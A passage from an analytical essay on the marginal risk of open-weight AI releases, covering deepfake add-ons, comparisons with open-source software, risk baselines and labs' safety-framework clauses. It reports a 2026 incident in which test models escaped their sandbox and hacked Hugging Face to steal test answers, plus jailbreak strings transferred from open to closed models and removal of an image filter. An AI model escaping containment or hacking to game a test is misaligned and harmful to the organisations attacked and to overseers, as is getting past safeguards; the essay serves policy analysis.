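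These editors run in Spaces, web pages where Hugging Face users let others try a model without downloading it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about three-fifths of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. These figures cover only visitors to certain Spaces and cannot be extended to everyone who uses open image models.

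An app can also depend on open weights without its users knowing. Its operator may download an open model, remove any restrictions and charge for access. Santiago Lakatos attributed the growth of such services to open models in one of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored. Many of the apps would still work without add-ons that depict real people, so open weights probably account for more of the harm than fine-tuning on individual victims does.

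Reports from victims do not establish how the images were made either. Report Remove, a British service for people under 18, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that included sexual images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), which gives these figures, uses "faked" for everything from AI generation to ordinary photo editing. Victims usually see only the picture and cannot tell what produced it.

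### Removing add-ons

A developer cannot recall a base model once it is public, but a host can still delete an add-on made to depict a particular person. The add-on's file often includes the person's name, and deleting it does not affect legitimate users of the base model.

Active enforcement seems to have some effect. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. Such files still circulate elsewhere, including on the forum with 202 models, but people have to look for them. That effort probably deters casual users far more than committed offenders.

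Hugging Face has mostly removed files after complaints. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company had deleted some of the models on a list the reporters sent it, but had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A year later, most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their files were gone. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan questioned what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

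Banning prolific uploaders would slow the supply. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the variants in the Oxford count, while half of the uploaders had shared only one. But models removed from one site can reappear on another, as the 5,000 on Hugging Face did. Deletion also doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, which work offline.

### Taking down images and criminal law

Victims can ask platforms to remove the images. Report Remove gets illegal images of children taken down and can block known ones before anyone posts them. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove synthetic sexual material, according to a news report reposted on jitendra.co. Blocking works well against copies of already reported images, but less well against someone with an add-on, who can make a new image each time.

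Criminal law can prohibit sharing an image, making it, or supplying the tool used to make it. Transformer reported in June 2026 that sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in both the US and the UK, while making them was illegal in the UK and some US states. Neither country had an explicit ban on distributing the tools in force, although the UK had passed one.

British law goes further on child abuse material. Pandey reports that it is now illegal to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute such a model, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. According to IWF, no US federal law explicitly covered these models as of March 2026. A US district court had also ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made abuse images, though not their production.

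The European Union has approved a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems designed to create nonconsensual sexual images. AI Forensics notes that the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against producing such images, but that its wording may be too narrow to cover every kind of harm. The ban should be easier to enforce against a company selling an app in Europe than against an anonymous person sharing an add-on on an encrypted channel, because that person is much harder to find.

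### How the evidence differs from that for phishing

A generated sexual image of a real person can humiliate or frighten that person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A phishing email, by contrast, causes a loss only if it gets past the filter, deceives the reader and leads to a payment. A study that shows a tool can make these sexual images has therefore already established much of what is needed for harm to occur.

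The tool is also easier to identify. People can rarely tell which model wrote an email, but an add-on named after a real person shows that somebody fine-tuned a model with that person in mind. Investigators can sometimes extract the training captions from the add-on file or find the names of add-ons in an image's metadata, unless the maker has removed this information.

Both cases lack a count of what would have happened without the release. Nobody knows how many people who now use an add-on would have used an app instead, or how many would have given up. App operators could supply part of the answer by disclosing which models they run. The police could supply another part by recording whether the images on a seized computer came from an add-on, an app or a closed service.

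## How misuse of fine-tuned models differs from misuse of open-source software

Programmers were publishing powerful open-source tools long before open-weight models existed, and criminals used some of them. One argument that open models are a new problem is that criminals mostly use open-source software as it is, for functions its developers built, whereas they can fine-tune a generative model on new data for a purpose its developer never built it for.

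The contrast is useful, but some software doesn't fit it, and neither does much of the misuse of models.

### Five test cases

Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into, comes with ready-made attacks on known security flaws. A company's security staff can run these attacks against the company's own computers, and an intruder can run them against someone else's without changing the code. The intruder is using a function that Metasploit's developers built for testing.

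Criminals do alter published code, as they did with Mirai. This malicious program appeared in 2016 and took over cameras and home routers by trying common factory passwords, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the code that fall, and other people soon wrote variants, some of which broke in through software flaws instead of passwords. Writing the variants required programming skill, though, and they still mainly took over devices. Mirai was also designed to cause harm, so it isn't an example of harmless software becoming harmful.

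Face-swapping software is the strongest counterexample, because its users supplied new data years before today's image generators existed. According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), several free tools were developed from a neural network that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" published.

FaceSwap, a free tool from 2017, trains a model on pictures of two people. The model's encoder learns to compress a picture of either face into a short numerical description of features such as pose and expression. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild a face from that description. To make a fake, the program compresses a picture of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder.

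Users' data can turn open-source software to a purpose its developers did not intend. FaceSwap's developers built the swapping function, but the user's pictures determine who appears in the video. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) reports that DeepFaceLab began in 2018 as a fork of FaceSwap, a copy that other people develop separately, and that both tools produced deepfakes found online. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), its developers' paper, gives the tool's purposes as entertainment and help with detecting forgeries. But most deepfakes online are nonconsensual pornography of women, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022).

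Some misuse of models involves no new training data. Someone who asks an unmodified model for a letter about a fictitious lottery win adds only a prompt. The developer built the model's ability to write letters, and the user commits fraud by sending the letter. Such misuse is closer to an intruder's use of Metasploit than to fine-tuning.

A model fine-tuned on one firm's stolen mail is the clearest example of this difference. The developer never saw the mail, and no version of the model wrote like the firm's finance director until the thief trained one. But the model could already write business email in many styles. The thief used the mail to direct that ability at one firm, much as a FaceSwap user supplies photographs to target one person.

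The contrast therefore holds for how people usually adapt software and models. They change a program by rewriting its code and a model by training it on examples. How much the harmful use would have surprised the developers is a matter of degree. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of sites that host models, notes that people also use software for tasks its creators did not envisage. But FaceSwap only swaps faces, whatever pictures it receives, while the model trained on stolen mail could just as easily have learned to imitate a doctor or a landlord.

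### Software and models compared

| | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting it | Somebody writes code | Somebody collects examples and runs a training program |
| Inspecting it | A programmer can read the code | Testers mostly have to try it out |
| Fixing a flaw | Often a small, complete correction | Usually more training, with partial results |
| Spreading the fix | Often automatic, and most users want it | Users choose, and some prefer the old version |
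| Range of uses | Usually narrow | Very wide |
| Running it | Almost any computer will do | Anything from a laptop to a cluster of servers |
| License | Allows any use | Sometimes forbids harmful uses |

Adapting a model takes less programming than adapting software, but it still takes some skill. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, thought that a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach someone enough to fine-tune a model, although suitable data might be harder to find. Many hobbyists now fine-tune models with less education than that. The difference between models and software is shrinking, however, because people can ask a coding model to alter a program for them.

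Some safeguards on models are ordinary software. Seger and colleagues point out that users could disable the safety filter of the image model Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of the program that ran the model, without changing the weights.

Defenders can read the code of a Metasploit attack to see which flaw it targets, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Gorwa and Veale add that even the training data may not reveal what a model can produce, because a model can combine facts from many documents. It might link somebody's professional biography to posts they wrote years earlier for a small circle of friends. A host may discover that a model can do this only once people are using it.

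The biggest practical difference is that users often have less reason to install fixes for a model than for a program. A flaw in a program usually endangers the person running it, so that person has a reason to install the update. A safety update to a model often removes something the model could do before, which gives some users a reason to keep the old version. That reason is stronger for a fraudster than for someone who wants an image generator to produce nude art, the example Seger and colleagues give.

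Seger and colleagues cite research finding that developers who build on open-source software usually fail to install updates. Some don't know an update exists, and others find it breaks something else. Reminders and automatic updates can reduce neglect, but they don't stop a user who deliberately avoids the fix.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, favor openness but count the inability to roll back a released model as a drawback. They expect attackers to lose interest in old open models as closed models, which are better monitored, improve. That may be true of an attacker who needs the most capable model available, but it is less convincing for a fraudster who needs polite business letters, which older models already write well.

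Software can be widely used without having a wide range of uses. Eiras and colleagues note that more than 60% of websites run on open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx, but those servers all do roughly the same job. A model may have fewer users but far more uses, so its developer has more kinds of misuse to anticipate. A site can remove a tool that has one harmful function with little effect on anyone else, but removing a general-purpose model would affect all its honest users.

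Running costs limit the misuse of models more than that of most software, but they are tiny compared with the cost of training a model. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, and 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

Open-source software licenses and model licenses differ more in their terms than in their effect. Open-source licenses allow harmful uses on principle. According to Stack Overflow, the Free Software Foundation argues that a license should not prohibit even using software for torture, because the ban would be unenforceable. The same objection applies to model licenses that forbid harmful uses.

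Even without a license, developers can still try to influence their users. Kapoor and colleagues cite *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) on efforts in open-source communities to discourage sexual deepfakes. They doubt that such efforts will be enough, because people can get the software in several other ways.

### Does openness make models safer?

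Many supporters of open models point to software's history. Eiras and colleagues argue that open source could succeed in generative AI as it did in software, provided that developers follow clear principles. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a simpler version of the case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), where he writes that openness exposes a technology to sunlight and so ends up making it safer. As an argument about misuse, this has roughly five steps:

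1. When programmers publish their work, outsiders find flaws that the authors missed.
2. Publication helps defenders more than attackers.
3. Defenders can fix what they find, and the fixes reach the people at risk.
4. Models resemble software in these respects.
5. Publishing weights will therefore reduce misuse overall.

Outsiders can find flaws in open models by examining the weights directly. Seger and colleagues accept this benefit but think its size depends on the kind of flaw. The developer of a closed model can fix simple bugs itself and pay outsiders to report others. Complicated safety problems may appear only after someone modifies a model, so the people studying them need deeper access. An early OpenAI program that rewarded people for reporting safety failures in ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but it seems to have found little that the company's own testers had missed.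 There may have been few failures left to find, or outsiders may have needed more access than the chat interface gave them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether each group would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether it can use that knowledge. They also consider how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

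The answers to most of these questions favor publishing software flaws. Flaws are plentiful, so attackers might well have found a given flaw themselves. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch usually removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates deliver it. Even so, researchers often warn the software's maker privately first, so that a patch is ready when the public learns of the flaw.

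Attackers are less able to produce model weights themselves than open-source software, because few could train a capable model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a publication but could not have produced its contents. For model weights, that zone includes almost everyone who can run or fine-tune a model, from fraudsters to small companies. A government with its own AI laboratory gains much less from a release.

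Attackers can also use published weights to learn about closed models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fixes will reach the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals used AI to fake the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained, and impossible to change with a software update.

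Shevlane and Dafoe find the same problem outside AI. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing flaws is normal in computer security, the researcher's own field.

Detection can partly replace a fix, and a published model may help people build detectors. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news, released it partly for that purpose. But they also found that the fakes left after a detector screened out the obvious ones were harder to catch, unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe add that detecting faked voices might require monitoring ordinary calls, some of which would trigger false alarms. Much of the harm from sexual deepfakes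 would remain even if detection were perfect.

AI researchers have been borrowing from computer security since at least 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The company called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before making it public. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them also objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, when software researchers often wait about one. Software researchers wait so that the maker can finish a patch, but no patch was coming that would have protected readers from GPT-2's convincing fake text.

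Publishing model weights is more like publishing Metasploit than like reporting a software flaw, because it gives people a tool. Metasploit can make software safer because defenders can use it to find known flaws they have failed to fix. A model that imitates a finance director doesn't reveal a flaw that anyone could fix in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth. Seger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open models but rely heavily on Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

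Neither paper measures how much harm open models add. Kapoor and colleagues scored studies against the six steps, using Seger and colleagues' paper as their cybersecurity example, and found that it gave no evidence of marginal risk. If the analogy with software fails, people lose one reason to expect open models to be safe, but they would still need evidence to show that a particular release is dangerous.

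### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides the strongest recent support for openness. An AI agent broke in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. Over a weekend, it collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack.

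Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. No person ordered the attack, so it was an accident rather than misuse. The incident bears on the argument about openness because of how Hugging Face responded.

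Hugging Face needed to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first gave the log to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained real attack commands, and the provider's safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

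Ng describes a milder version of the same problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check the security of OpenWorker, its open-source AI agent, but neither completed the review. The team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng reports that several security officers have complained of similar refusals.

Both anecdotes come from parties with a stake in the debate, because Ng campaigns for open models and Hugging Face's business depends on them. Neither shows how often closed models refuse requests from defenders. Still, the refusals were real, and the safeguards were working as intended, since the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

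Others have drawn broader conclusions from the attack than Hugging Face did. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own servers before an attack begins.

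Closed developers can address the refusals without publishing weights. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to get an answer. Small volunteer projects may find it harder to join, though. Members also still have to send their data to another company, and better safeguards on closed models would not change that, so confidentiality is the more lasting argument for open weights here.

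Hugging Face does not mention fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Its experience supports letting defenders run a model privately, but provides little evidence about the value of letting them retrain one. A developer who publishes weights so that defenders can run a model privately also makes it possible to retrain it.

### Attackers get the same tool

An attacker can also download GLM-5.2, use it to analyze attack commands just as an investigator can, and keep that work equally private.

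Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. The July attack is weak evidence for this because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and run the test without its usual filters, which let the models hack freely. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also stresses what models can do once someone removes their safeguards. A criminal using the public version would have to get around those safeguards, so, as with phishing, the harm that open weights add depends on how often closed providers stop people.

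The attack also undercut the argument that open models add little to hacking. Eiras and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence AI could discover previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's models found such a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for developers, and used it to reach the internet. Those models were closed, but the claim was about AI in general, so it no longer holds.

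Giving attackers and defenders the same tool can still shift the balance between them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders know their own systems better, and a single patch can stop every attacker who relied on that flaw. These advantages help only if defenders look for flaws first and users install the patch.

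Who gains most from an open release depends on what tools each group already had. A large company can probably arrange access to a closed model, and a government's hackers may already have good tools. The release matters more to volunteers who maintain free software and to criminals who could not get past a closed model's safeguards. Hugging Face's experience is evidence that one defender gained, but criminals who found GLM-5.2 equally useful would have had no reason to report it.

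In hacking, attackers and defenders both want a model to find flaws. A model fine-tuned on a firm's stolen email to impersonate its employees gives the firm no comparable advantage. The firm could train an identical model and perhaps use it to test its staff, but the weakness is their trust in familiar colleagues, which they need to do their jobs.

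## Choosing what a release is compared with

How much a new model helps a criminal depends on what the criminal could already use. Every estimate of marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, which developers choose for themselves.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines a developer might use: people's performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. Studies of uplift typically compare a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers' use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent, so two companies that both report a low marginal risk may mean different things.

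### One model, four baselines

A hypothetical open-weight model is good at breaking into the networks of small companies. In the year after its release, intruders cause an expected $150 million in losses. The table compares this figure with the expected losses in four worlds without the release. Each world includes everything in the rows above it.

| Invented baseline | Losses without the release | Added by the release |
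|---|---|---|
| Web search and older hacking tools | $100 million | $50 million |
| Closed models with their safeguards | $120 million | $30 million |
| Open models already published | $140 million | $10 million |
| A rival's similar open model, one month later | $149.2 million | $0.8 million |

In the last row, losses run at $140 million a year for one month and $150 million a year for the other eleven. The release only brings the extra harm forward by a month, so it adds a twelfth of $10 million, or about $830,000, to the year's losses.

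All four subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. Most of the $50 million comes from models that other companies have already released, and withholding this one would not undo that. The relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to publish is therefore $10 million or $0.8 million, depending on how much it trusts the forecast about its rival. The $50 million figure is more useful to a government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made small companies less safe.

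Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. If this model had come out before the weaker open ones, it would have added $30 million, and they might have added nothing.

### Closed models as the baseline

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses closed models as its baseline, to separate the effects of openness from those of generative AI in general. It recommends comparing an open model with the most similar commercial closed model.

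They think this comparison shows that people sometimes exaggerate the risks of openness. They accept that several studies found fewer safety and security problems in closed models. But users can get around closed models' safeguards, for example by writing a request in a cipher or in another language. Closed models can also leak, as one from the French company Mistral did through an early customer.

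As with phishing, the comparison depends on how much misuse closed providers prevent. Suppose that closed models with no safeguards would add $50 million to the losses in the example. The $120 million baseline in the table is then correct if safeguards prevent 60% of this. If they prevented only 20%, the baseline would be $140 million, and the open model would add $10 million to it instead of $30 million.

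Eiras and colleagues also compare models with web search, arguing that a model may make no difference to someone who could find the same information online. This is a reasonable point about information, but it applies less well to work that a model does itself, such as checking thousands of systems for a flaw. Models do far more of that work now than in 2024.

### Competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage severe risks from their AI models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the wording of five of these at that time.

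| Company and version | Comparison | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model without comparable safeguards | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta, February 2025 | Any other way to carry out the attack | "would not occur without this particular model" |
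| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information | "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and tools | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the rival's model exists, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company lower its security if a model is no more capable than public ones with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for letting comparisons with competitors justify a release.

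Meta's definition depends most heavily on the baseline, because it counts a model as critical only if a particular attack could not happen without that model. If two companies each had a model that made the same attack possible, then on a literal reading neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other.

Anthropic, the sixth company, has since changed its policy. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". By May 2025 it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

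Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, no longer promises to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals do. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does commit to staying in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. The strictest rules therefore bind Anthropic only if its rivals are careful, whereas under the 2025 clause a careless rival could release it from strict rules.

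Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the other companies may also have revised theirs since October 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic justify these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once a rival offers the same capability without them. Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. All three conditions are doubtful when the rival's model is open-weight. Someone who has only used a chatbot may not manage to run an open model, so a closed provider that relaxed its safeguards because of an open release could help people the release never reached. A more skilled attacker could use the open model for requests that the closed one refuses, and the closed one for difficult steps that look innocent.

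An open-weight release could add harm indirectly by leading closed developers to weaken their own safeguards. They might do this because users can remove the open model's safeguards, which makes it a rival without comparable protection. An estimate that assumes closed models' safeguards stay the same would leave out this harm.

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

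### Distance from the closed frontier

In 2026 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, proposed the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which bases the level of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that matches them would get standardized tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance.

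This would save small developers a lot of work and focus effort where a release is most likely to add something new. Because the best open model is about three months behind on a general index, few releases today would face the strictest treatment.

The weakness of this baseline is that it includes what closed models can do even when criminals can't use them. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release because of concerns about hacking. If a restricted model like Mythos sets the frontier, a somewhat weaker open model could fall below it and still give criminals an ability they have never had.

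The frontier also moves as closed models improve. A model that would need an outside audit in spring might need only self-governance by winter, even though it would still be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network.

Concordia AI and Z.ai set some limits that don't depend on the frontier. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", such as for biological threats or hacking. They would also set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after fine-tuning. A model's distance from the frontier would therefore affect how thoroughly developers test it, but not how much danger is acceptable. However, a simplified test is more likely to miss a model that has crossed a red line. Z.ai also benefits if developers behind the frontier face lighter rules, although it let vetted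 security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

### How small increases accumulate

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable.

Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5%. The total risk is then 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original. If annual losses started at $100 million, the first release would add $5 million and the tenth $7.8 million. A reviewer who compares each model with the level just before its release, and approves any increase below 10%, would approve all ten. A reviewer who compares each model with the original level, and allows at most 25% above it, would reject the fifth.

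As in the earlier example with email filters, better defenses could hide the increase. If defenses cut losses by 5% with each release, losses would end about 2% lower than they began, but without the increase they would have ended 40% lower.

This calculation assumes that each model adds some risk beyond that of the earlier ones. Ten near-copies of one model would not raise the risk by 63%, because an attacker needs only one of them.

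Bengio and colleagues cite two papers on accumulation. One is Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The other is Uchechukwu Ajuzieogu's *The Term Structure of AI Risk* (2025), on how to price long-term uncertainty about AI.

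Alaga and Chen base their argument on company policies and the logic of baselines, not on a measured rise in harm. Several later warnings, including those in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and by Williams and colleagues, draw on their paper and so are not independent evidence. The arithmetic is sound, but it is still unknown how much harm real releases have added.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* applies the warning to open weights. It argues that developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, and calls that "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

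### A fixed date, a ceiling or shared accounts

One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on the same fixed date, so that the baseline can't rise over time. Anthropic does this for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. Its example of a reference point is a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

A baseline without AI becomes more hypothetical every year, however. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates this baseline risk largely from how often attacks happened in the past, and those records are increasingly out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry group, objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. It adds that a fixed standard could hold back a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

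Comparing every release with a fixed date also counts the effects of earlier releases against each developer. In the example with ten models, the level is 5% above the original after the first release and 63% above it after the tenth. Adding up all ten figures gives 321%, about five times the actual increase.

A ceiling on total risk would limit accumulation directly, but somebody would have to set it and measure the total. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores every company it reviewed below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders can verify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing risk in absolute numbers rather than percentages, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. But Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than a difference in risk, since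 catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances.

A ceiling may also force a developer to withhold a model no more dangerous than those of other developers, because their models have already used up the allowed risk. If the total risk turns out to be too high, closed developers can tighten their safeguards, but nobody can do the same for weights already published. A ceiling for open-weight releases would therefore need a wide safety margin.

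The third remedy is shared accounting, in which developers use the same baselines and publish their estimates so that somebody can keep a running total of the added risk. Zhang notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish. Companies would also have to disclose test results and safeguards that they may prefer to keep confidential. Even with full disclosure, they could disagree about how much risk each company added, because a model's marginal risk depends on which models came out before it.

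A developer can easily carry out part of this remedy, though, by publishing two figures for each release, one measured from a fixed date and one against existing models. For the imagined hacking model, these would be $50 million and $10 million. If the first figure kept growing from release to release while the second stayed small, readers could see the small increases adding up. Anthropic's policy now requires regular reports on the overall risk from its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should be candid even when a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk.

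### "Someone else will release it anyway"

The lowest figure for the imagined model, $0.8 million, depends on a forecast that a rival will publish something similar in a month. A developer could use that forecast to argue that holding back would achieve nothing. Whether that argument is right depends on how certain the rival's release is, how soon it will come, and what defenders could do in the meantime.

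Even a little doubt about whether the rival will publish greatly increases the estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it publishes in a month and a 20% chance that nobody publishes a similar model all year. The release then adds an expected 0.8 × $0.83 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $2.7 million, more than three times the original figure.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will publish a model. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. But competitors watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. One company's restraint may make the others more cautious, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the comparison, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

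The rival's model also has to be similar in the ways that matter to people who would misuse it. A model that needs a cluster of servers is a poor substitute for one that runs on a home computer, even if the two get the same test scores.

The amount a release adds is proportional to its head start over the rival. If the rival is certain to publish but needs six months, the release adds $5 million in its first year. Going by the general index, a company that published the weights of the best closed model today would make that level of ability openly available about three months early. The head start would be longer in hacking, where open models are further behind. A developer whose model is no better than an existing open one doesn't need a forecast, since anyone can already download the alternative.

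A delay can prevent more harm than the sums so far assume if defenders use the time. Suppose $4 million of the losses come from software flaws that the model can find and that software makers could fix with a month's notice. Giving them the model a month before everyone else would save that $4 million as well as the $0.8 million from the delay itself. A delay without early access would save much less, because the software makers would not know what to fix. With sexual images of real people, there is no software flaw to fix, but a delay could still spare some of the people whom users would have targeted in that month.

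The developer also has reason to wait, because it cannot reverse a release if the rival then decides not to publish. If it waits, it can still publish next month if the rival does.

Even if the forecast is right, it only shows that one developer's restraint would change little. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* similarly objects that the concept of marginal risk lets developers feel bad only about their own small contribution to a large danger.

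OpenAI's 2025 clause avoids part of the problem, because the company may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has built or released a comparable model. Anthropic's clause from the same year also covered rivals who were about to pass a threshold. A developer of open-weight models could adopt OpenAI's stricter test and wait until its rival had published. It would lose the attention that comes with being first, but it would no longer have to guess what its rival would do.

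## Worst-case testing before a release

To compare a new open-weight model with what criminals already have, a developer has to know what an attacker could do with the new model. An attacker can retrain it, so testing it as shipped is not enough. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore ran a malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as an attacker could.

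### The model an attacker would use

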